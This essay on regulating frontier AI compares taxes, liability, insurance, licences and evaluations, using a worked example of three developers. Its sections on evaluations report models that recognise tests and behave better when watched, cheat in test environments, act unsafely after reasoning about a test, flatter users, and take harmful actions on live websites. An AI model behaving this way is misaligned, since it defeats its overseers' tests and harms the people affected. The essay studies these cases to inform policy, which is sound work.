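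A tax on computing power would generally fall most heavily on the most capable models, because they need a lot of it. But it might not favour safe models over dangerous ones, since both may need the same amount. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also warns that companies may move their computation to wherever taxes are lowest, and that tax collectors will struggle to separate AI from a data centre's other work. The paper supports taxation partly because companies already know how to file tax returns, and because the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority when other legislation often needs more. The revenue could also pay for expert regulators, who might work out what the tax should be.

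More expensive computing power could make AI less safe, since developers also use it for safety research. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager modelled competing developers who divide their spending between performance and safety. When the developers were evenly matched, a higher price for computing power made them safer only if extra resources improved performance faster than they improved safety.

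A subsidy for safety avoids this problem by making only the safeguard cheaper. Without liability, the safeguard in the example costs developer (a) 0.75 more than it saves that developer, so a subsidy slightly above 0.75 would persuade (a) to install it. Developer (c) expects to save only 0.225 and would need a subsidy of nearly 2.8. Developer (b) counts the savings to everyone, so it would buy the safeguard without a subsidy. But somebody has to decide what counts as safety, and developers have a strong incentive to claim the subsidy for work they would have done anyway.

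### Liability when the company cannot pay

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deserves the central place because it directly addresses the core problem, which he takes to be an externality. If he is right, liability is a natural remedy, but developers (b) and (c) show how much the choice of remedy depends on the diagnosis.

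Even if Weil's diagnosis is right, current American law falls short. Victims suing for negligence must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. To do so, they have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and declining to build the system does not count, as Weil explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. Negligence law therefore does very little about ignorance of the remedy. If nobody has invented a safeguard, a developer can go ahead with a system it knows to be dangerous without being negligent.

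Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) defines as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is a standard example. A developer under strict liability has a reason to wait until somebody invents the safeguard.

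Strict liability still works only if the company can pay. Suppose developer (a) can pay only 100 of the 950 before it goes bankrupt. It then expects 10 - 0.05 × 150 = 2.5 and builds. Liability would stop it only if it could pay more than 150. Writing in Noema about an AI system that kills a million people, Weil argues that once the damages would bankrupt the company, it has no further financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. A safeguard that would save 900,000 of those people could be worth nothing to the company's shareholders.

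Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether real developers could pay $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, based on their mid-2025 finances, but most of the start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money. The leading start-ups have grown enormously since then, so $20 billion may no longer be hard for them to pay. But catastrophes can cost far more. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the direct health losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion for the United States alone, while the largest technology companies were worth a few trillion dollars each in 2025. If humans went extinct, no courts would be left to make developers pay.

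In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. This is a serious problem for liability, so he proposes collecting some of the money early through punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe, the court would charge the company for that risk as well as for the harm.

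Suppose again that the company can pay at most 100, and that nobody can collect anything after a full disaster. The expected harm to outsiders is 47.5. If half of all such systems cause a near miss, a court can charge 95 for each near miss. Developer (a) then expects to pay 47.5 and stops. If near misses are as rare as disasters, at 5 percent, the court would have to charge 950 but could collect only 100. Developer (a) then expects 10 - 2.5 - 5 = 2.5 and builds. The scheme works only if near misses are much more common than disasters, and Weil accepts that it would not work very well if developers expected few of them.

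Developer (c) would probably also underestimate how often near misses happen. If it thought they were ten times rarer than they are, it would expect to pay 4.75 instead of 47.5 and would still build. But a near miss would at least give it evidence of its mistake while there was still time to act.

Weil also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without doing much about the catastrophes. He would therefore base the damages on how closely the two are connected. A company would pay most when the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This is sensible but difficult, because a court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened and judge which precautions would have made it less likely. A great advantage of ordinary liability is that nobody in government needs to know these things, and Weil's change gives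 up much of it.

American law would also have to change substantially. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that did not occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change. Legislatures could also announce the rule in advance, which matters if AI advances faster than lawsuits do.

Other scholars propose making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer cannot. Trout and colleagues argue that this would give companies a reason to police one another. But it would not raise enough money to cover the largest disasters. When a reader suggested sharing liability among everyone involved in a system, Weil replied in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that this would increase the maximum payout by less than a factor of ten.

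### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration has embraced liability without these repairs. Officials argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer or the customer who deployed an AI agent pays for the damage it does. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for software acting by itself. In the same article, Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

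Members of Congress have proposed two kinds of liability for AI developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers who fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The senators' bill depends on somebody knowing what a reasonable limit is, while Trahan's draft would affect developers even when nobody does. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, has also published a model bill that applies strict liability to catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. Under any strict liability law, a bankrupt company might still be unable to pay for the harm it caused.

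European lawmakers have moved away from liability. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. In October 2026 the European Parliament split over whether to bring it back, with Socialists and Greens in favour and the centre-right opposed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A German court nevertheless held Google liable in June for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). But a large company can easily afford to pay for harms like false search summaries.

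### Insurance as a second opinion

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A developer could train or release a model only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford. This helps with developer (c), because the price depends on what the insurer believes about the risk. An insurer that knew the true odds would charge at least 47.5 to cover the whole 950, and (c) would stop even without learning the odds itself. Compulsory insurance addresses ignorance as well as incentives if the insurer knows more than the developer.

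The insurance also has to cover enough of the damage. If the policy pays out at most 100, a fair premium is 5. Developer (a) then expects to gain 2.5 and (c) expects to gain 4.75, so both buy the policy and build.

Insurers normally set premiums using past claims. Trout and colleagues doubt that this will work for AI agents, because the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so past claims soon describe obsolete systems. They propose that insurers instead test the systems to measure how often they fail in normal use and how badly they fail under attack. Nuclear insurers already do something similar, varying premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' safety reports. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.) Such tests seem well suited to risks like an agent leaking customer data, but much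 less suited to disasters that have never occurred.

Insurance can also make a company more careless, since someone else pays for its mistakes. Trout thinks insurers could do more good than harm if the law required cover specifically for catastrophes and encouraged the few leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The members would have a reason to inspect one another, as owners of American nuclear plants do. But the mutual may misjudge the same risks as its members. If every member believed (c)'s figure of 0.5 percent, the mutual would charge 4.75 for full cover, and (c) would build.

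Insurers are not close to covering catastrophes. Most of their exposure to AI comes from older policies that don't mention it. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard clause excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and several large insurers have filed their own exclusions. Regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these exclusions by July, according to Trout and colleagues. Policies written specifically for AI pay out at most $50 million, one four-hundredth of the $20 billion that Trout considered. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are two of the ways an AI catastrophe might happen.

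This leaves the government to cover the largest losses. For American nuclear accidents, private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In a similar scheme for AI, the government could charge developers a premium based on how dangerous their systems are. Trout observes that this premium would in effect be a corrective tax. To set the premium, the government would again need to know the probability of disaster. If it offered the cover free, it would be subsidising the danger.

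### Making second place less terrible

A company in a race also worries about what it loses if a rival wins. A windfall clause would reduce that loss by having developers promise in advance to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied how such a promise would affect a race.

In their model, each company has a capability score and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows it down, so the winner is the company with the highest capability minus safety. If the leader is 0.3 ahead and each company considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.3 before its rival overtakes it. That leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

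Now suppose the winner must donate half the prize to causes the companies care about, and they value each donated dollar at 80 percent of a dollar they keep. A company then gains something even if its rival wins, so it is less willing to risk disaster to prevent that. The leader's safety rises to 0.54 and the chance of disaster falls to 46 percent. If the winner must donate 80 percent of the prize, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

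The result depends on companies valuing the donations. If they regard the donated money as lost, the clause makes no difference in this model, because losing the race is still as bad as a disaster. In the three numbered cases, where the developer would lose more in a disaster than it would gain by winning, a smaller prize alone might sway a selfish developer. But the clause would have to take more than 75 percent of the gain to stop (a) and more than 97.5 percent to stop (c).

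Companies must also agree to the clause and keep their word. Bova and colleagues suggest making it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that nobody gives up an advantage by signing first. They find that companies have more to gain from joining when the race is more dangerous, but companies that underrate the danger would not see this. A winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the courts just when it owes the most money.

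### One speed limit for everyone

A common rule on pace, like the one in Gan's model, deals with rivals more directly. It binds every developer, so it doesn't need to make safety profitable or disasters more expensive.

The race model that Bova and colleagues use shows why it matters which companies a safety rule binds. Suppose three companies have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Without regulation, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If a government forces only the leader to be completely safe, the leader can no longer win and the other two race each other. The new front-runner is only 0.1 ahead, so it wins with a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

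A one-sided limit doesn't always backfire. If the third company's capability were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same rule would reduce the chance of disaster to 50 percent. In Gan's model, too, a single developer that slowed down made everyone safer. The effect depends on how closely matched the remaining companies are, so a country that limits only its own developers would need to know how closely matched the foreign ones are.

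Even if a rule binds everybody, someone has to choose the maximum pace. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests tying that maximum to progress in safety research, so that companies can speed up as safeguards improve. Inspectors would have to measure how capable each company's systems are and how much capability the available safeguards can handle. They would also have to detect secret projects, because companies would again fear losing the lead if a rival could work in secret.

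Once a government enforces the limit, all three developers must obey it, whatever they believe. But their beliefs affect whether they would accept it voluntarily. An informed company has a selfish reason to want the rule, as the companies in Gan's model did. Developer (c) believes the danger is a tenth of its true size, so it may well see the rule as an expensive delay and lobby against it.

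## Which proposals work by telling developers what they do not know?

Researchers can try to correct a mistaken belief like developer (c)'s without changing what the developer wants. They can test the developer's model, examine its internal workings, predict what the next model will do, or report what earlier models did wrong. This work reduces ignorance of the danger, but developers mostly can't learn from it how to make a model safe. For that they need alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend.

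| Kind of work | What it can reveal | Ignorance it reduces | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | What a model can do, such as help make a weapon | Of the danger | The developer, and others if it publishes |
| Tests of tendencies | What a model does when it has a choice, such as cheat | Of the danger | The developer, and others if it publishes |
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model as it works | Mainly of the danger | Whoever has access to the model's internals |
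| Forecasting | What later models will be able to do, and when | Of the danger | Anyone who reads the forecast |
| Incident reporting | What has already gone wrong | Of the danger, sometimes of the remedy | Mainly other developers and governments |
| Alignment research | How to make a model behave as intended | Of the remedy | Any developer, if researchers publish |

A developer usually sees its own results first, and others learn of them only if the developer publishes them or an auditor can demand them. Incident reports mostly inform others, since the company that had the accident often knows about it already.

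### When information is worth having

A finding is valuable only if it could change what somebody does. Zhang and Esposito derive this rule in *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) for companies that test the AI agents they use. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises test designers to specify which decision depends on the result before they build a test.

We can work out what a test is worth in the running example. Developers (b) and (c) both put the chance of disaster at 0.5 percent. Suppose this is because they see a one in ten chance that their system is dangerous, in which case the chance of disaster is 5 percent, and they think it is harmless otherwise. A perfect test would show them whether their system is dangerous or harmless.

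Without the test, the public-spirited developer (b) builds the system and expects 15. With the test, it builds a harmless system, worth 20, and abandons a dangerous one, worth -30, so it expects 0.9 × 20 = 18. The test is therefore worth 3 to it. The selfish developer (c) expects 7.5 even from a dangerous system, so it builds whatever the result and the test is worth nothing to it.

The answer changes if somebody has invented the safeguard described earlier, which removes nine tenths of the danger.

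| Circumstances | Worth of the test to (b) | Worth of the test to (c) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard exists | 3 | 0 |
| The safeguard costs 3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| The safeguard costs 1 | 0.9 | 0.125 |
| The safeguard is free | 0 | 0 |
| No safeguard exists, but the developer pays for all harm | 3 | 4 |

If the safeguard is free, both developers install it without testing. If it costs 1, (c) installs it only if a test shows the system is dangerous. So once the remedy is cheap enough, (c) can use a warning it would otherwise ignore. Full liability has a larger effect, because (c) would then abandon a dangerous system and pay up to 4 to find out whether it had one.

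These figures are for a perfect test. If a test flagged every dangerous system but also more than one in six of the harmless ones, (b) would do better to ignore the alarm and build anyway, so the test would again be worth nothing.

Ignorant developers also undervalue tests. If developer (b) thought there was only a one in a hundred chance that its system was dangerous, it would pay at most 0.3 for the test, even though the system is dangerous and the test would save society 30. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that even when a test's findings are accurate, a company may let other priorities override them, much as OpenAI overruled the testers who thought its GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

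### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the concern, shared by many governments, that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

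Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. More people in the AI group also completed each intermediate step that the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

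Hong and colleagues had planned this trial around success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. A result like that would have been a strong reason to add filters against biological misuse, so the trial was well worth running for a developer that had no filters and was waiting for the result to decide whether its model needed them. It was worth much less to a developer that would have kept its existing filters whatever the result.

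The actual result is a poor reason to remove filters, because it leaves a lot of doubt and the possible harm is an epidemic. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. A developer that initially thought AI was equally likely to make no difference or to double the odds should still give the doubling about a 30 percent chance after seeing four successes against five.

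The developer can reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, and that tests on a computer poorly predict performance in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Anyone who had seen only that result would probably have expected AI to help novices much more in the laboratory than it did.

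But the trial provides little evidence about trained biologists or people with better tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also left out some of the difficulty, since participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Models have also changed since then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, by September 2026 the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. A company that had relied on the 2025 trial to release such a model without biological safeguards would have made a serious mistake.

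Results can go out of date even faster than that. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants and found that its reliability shifted even between recorded updates. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest change they saw from any update. They call this estimate imprecise, but it suggests that a single test before release is not enough.

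### Models that recognise tests

In tests of tendencies, unlike in the biology trial, a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Current models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from both and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did better than its predecessors.

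Recognising a test sometimes changes a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. It took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line had hardly any effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

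*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous tasks when it appeared to suspect a test, and in 39 percent otherwise. But suspicion didn't reliably make the models careful. One model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then did the dangerous thing because it guessed that it was expected to complete the task.

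Tests can therefore understate or exaggerate the danger a model poses. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to 35 models with openly available weights. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance from 18 to 13 percent, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12 percent. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points, so a test that looks like a game could exaggerate the danger.

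In the running example, suppose a dangerous system recognises the test and behaves well four times out of five. The test's value to (b) then falls from 3 to 0.6. (b) also learns very little from a pass, which lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only from 10 percent to about 8.

Interpretability could help researchers detect when a model has recognised a test, even if the model never says so. Nayan and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal activity of two small models. They then reworded the prompts until the models' own answers about which prompts were tests were no better than guesses, but the detectors could still distinguish tests from ordinary use almost perfectly. The researchers could also change some of the models' behaviour by altering this activity, so interpretability might provide remedies as well as warnings.

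Anthropic uses similar tools on its largest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong author cheema, discusses the company's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, internal evidence connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic reports neither how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour nor in which direction. Readers therefore learn that many of the test results are suspect, but not how to correct them. That is still useful to a developer willing to delay a release until it has a better test.

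### Forecasts of AI progress

All of these methods need an existing model. A developer that wants safeguards ready for its next model also has to predict what that model will be able to do.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 94 percent in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in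 about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

Some predictions overestimated AI progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised the figure to about 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

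Todd's record is strong evidence that developers should prepare earlier than the typical forecast suggests. It is weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the number of misses suggests, because most of them happened when progress sped up in 2024 and many people expected it to slow down again. Faster progress also doesn't automatically mean greater danger. The experts and superforecasters who predicted the results of the biology trial overestimated how much the models would help, expecting AI to raise the success rate from 12 to 27 percent.

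Developers also need conditional forecasts, which Todd did not score. For example, a developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how the release would change the chance of a disaster. AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the ten best systems statistically tied with ten professional forecasters on ordinary questions. But Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes an experiment from about a year earlier in which AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind the best humans on these. He also notes that AI progress is the one field where the usual forecasting techniques seem to fail. In the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem that year at only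 5 percent.

### Incident reports

An incident report doesn't depend on anyone imagining the right test in advance. In October 2026, Anthropic published an account of things its models had done by mistake on real websites during evaluations and internal use. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, lists a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved homicide and 20 submissions of visa forms. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet. The report gave other developers a reason to do the same before they had an accident of their own. (Some of the harm came from the tests themselves, so information can cost more than the money spent on getting it.)

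An incident can change a developer's beliefs without much effect on its decisions. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It still released Fable 5.1 in September. That may have been the right decision, but the disclosures would have been useful in making it only if they could have led Anthropic not to release the model.

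### Making safety cheaper

Research into remedies affects incentives as well as ignorance, because even the informed and selfish developer (a) will install a safeguard that is cheap enough, without being taxed, sued or persuaded to care.

Real safeguards can also lower a model's performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), a software blogger called paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on a coding benchmark than Mythos 5.1, although they are the same model. The difference came from Fable's cybersecurity safeguards, which interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Developers can reduce this interference by making the safeguards more precise, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

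A good safeguard can even increase what a developer earns. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong safeguards against misuse are what allow the company to offer Fable to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to improve the safeguards. But it works only because Anthropic won't sell the less protected version to everybody. A selfish company with no such policy, and no law or lawsuit to fear, could sell the dangerous version to everyone and save itself the trouble. (Cheaper safety may also tempt developers to release more dangerous models.)

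These safeguards mostly stop people from misusing a model. Alignment research aims to change how the model itself behaves, and it is harder to tell when that has worked. Across peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Anthropic may have found a better way to train honest models, or it may have trained a model that is better at noticing when someone is checking. A developer that can't tell which happened doesn't know whether it has a remedy, so research into remedies depends on good tests of the danger.

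### The effects that no test can show

The most serious objection to relying on tests is that no test shows what happens when a whole society uses AI for years. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that the most consequential effects of AI develop over time in real settings, often because people adapt to it, misuse it or rely on it too much. Current evaluations largely overlook these effects. A laboratory study like that of Hong and colleagues, who observed 153 people for eight weeks, cannot show what happens to a country whose workers have depended on AI for a decade.

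This objection matters a great deal for Barnett's diagnosis because he was worried about ignorance of the long-term effects of wide AI use, the kind of ignorance that evaluations reduce least. Someone who accepts his diagnosis therefore can't simply conclude that developers should run more tests.

A reasonable reply is that developers don't have to foresee everything if they expand the use of AI in small steps and watch what happens after each. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, but it began to withdraw its flattering update to GPT-4o within three days of launching it. Slower effects, such as workers losing skills, would take longer to notice, but they should still show up in the companies and schools that adopt AI first, while others have time to change course.

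The reply works only if the harm shows up before developers take too many more steps. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Fable 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later. At that pace, a harm that took a year to appear would emerge after five more releases, and somebody would have to work out which release had caused it. A step that looks small may also turn out to be large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

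People must also be able to undo the step, because information that arrives after an irreversible decision can't change it. Small steps therefore seem to work well against slow, reversible harms, such as overreliance on AI at work. They help much less with a system that might escape its developer's control, because the first clear sign of trouble could come too late for anyone to switch it off.

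## How should licences, audits and disclosure rules be sorted?

A corrective tax addresses incentives and a laboratory trial addresses ignorance. Licences, audits and disclosure rules are harder to sort, because two rules with the same name can fix different problems. To sort one, we have to look at who finds out about the danger and who can then stop the system.

### What a developer must do to get a licence

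A licence is official permission a developer needs before training or releasing a system, and officials can attach very different conditions to it. In the running example, only developer (a) knows that the chance of disaster is 5 percent, while (b) and (c) put it at 0.5 percent. Suppose a perfect test for the danger exists.

| Condition of the licence | (a) Selfish, informed | (b) Public-spirited, mistaken | (c) Selfish, mistaken |
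|---|---|---|---|
| Run the test, then decide | 7.5, builds | -30, stops | 7.5, builds |
| Pass the test | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Pass a test for some other danger | 7.5, builds | 15, builds | 9.75, builds |
| Install the safeguard that costs 3 | 6.75, builds with it | 16.5, builds with it | 6.98, builds with it |

A licence that only requires a test addresses ignorance, so it stops only (b). If officials can also refuse a licence to any developer that fails the test, they can stop all three. But if they test for the wrong thing, all three get their licences. For example, officials who check only whether a system can help make biological weapons will pass one that is likely to escape its developer's control. (b) may then take the pass as evidence that it was right.

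If the safeguard already exists, officials can require it. Every developer still finds building worthwhile, and society gains 12 from each system instead of losing 30. Requiring it is better than a flat tax, which would block the safer system too, but officials have to know which safeguard works.

The diagnosis also affects who should run the test. A licence for the dangerous system is worth 7.5 to developer (a), so it would spend up to 7.5 on getting past the examiners. Developer (b) would spend nothing on this, because it wants to know the test result. If ignorance were the only problem, the government could let companies test their own models.

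In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a licence that depends on test results. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. A public agency could do the testing, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers.

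This licence would stop all three developers if the tests worked and the danger was one of the four. Its main weakness is that the veto applies only to release, which is too late for some harms. A model can escape control or speed up dangerous research while only its developer is using it, and the mishaps that Anthropic reported in October happened during evaluations and internal use.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require developers to get permission in advance. But since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* The evaluations address ignorance, while the fines and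 market restrictions address incentives. If the Commission uses these powers only after a model's release, they suit harms that it can still stop by taking the model off the market.

### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares making companies pay for accidents with telling them how to behave. The better choice depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to administer.

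The reasoning is easiest to follow in the formal version, which Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had published a year earlier. A company spends *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. The harm from an accident, *h*, differs from one company to another. Society wants each company to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

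A company that faces liability instead minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *t* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*),

where *t* is the chance that somebody sues and *y* is everything the company owns. If the victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same and liability works perfectly. Otherwise the company spends too little on care. Regulation doesn't have this weakness, but officials in the model can't observe each company's *h*. They have to set one standard for everybody, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

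In Shavell's numerical example, possible harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. Liability does better than regulation if companies have $70,000 in assets and face a 65 percent chance of a lawsuit, but regulation does better if they have $60,000 and the chance is 50 percent. Using both is often best, with a lower standard than officials would otherwise set. If companies have $80,000 and face a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard drops from about $86 spent on care to $70. It then affects only companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already makes the others spend more than the standard requires.

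For frontier AI, the two conditions about payment and lawsuits favour regulation whenever the harm is large enough to bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Lawsuits may also fail over smaller harms if victims can't prove what caused them. Shavell gives the example of a lung cancer that might have come from the victim's workplace, from medical X-rays or from neither. The victims of a hacker who used models from three companies would have a similar difficulty, and so would workers who slowly lost their skills by relying on AI.

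Liability is normally cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. Shavell (2012) later examined this advantage in more detail in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. It is a good reason not to license the thousands of businesses that use AI agents. The saving matters much less at the frontier, where there are only a few companies to inspect and, in our example, stopping one dangerous system is worth 30 to society.

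Knowledge is the hardest condition to apply. Developers know much more than officials about their own unreleased models, which favours liability. But governments employ weapons experts, and an agency that collects incident reports from every company will hear about accidents that a single company would miss. In Shavell's extended model, regulation can be better than liability when officials know about a danger that companies greatly underestimate, even if the companies are able to pay.

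That extension assumes that officials can't share what they know with the companies. If they could, liability might be enough, since full liability and correct information together stopped all three of our developers. More importantly, a developer's ignorance is a reason to regulate only if the regulator knows more. Barnett's diagnosis was that nobody can easily predict the effects of AI, which would include the regulator. So someone who accepts that diagnosis doesn't yet have a reason to prefer regulation.

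Together, the conditions support regulating the catastrophic risks of frontier models and leaving most everyday harms to the courts. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung took a similar view in Lawfare, writing that they would probably choose regulation over tort law for frontier AI if they had to pick one. Weil's reply does not solve the problem of companies that can't pay damages.

### The White House accord

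On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general; see Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*.) Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

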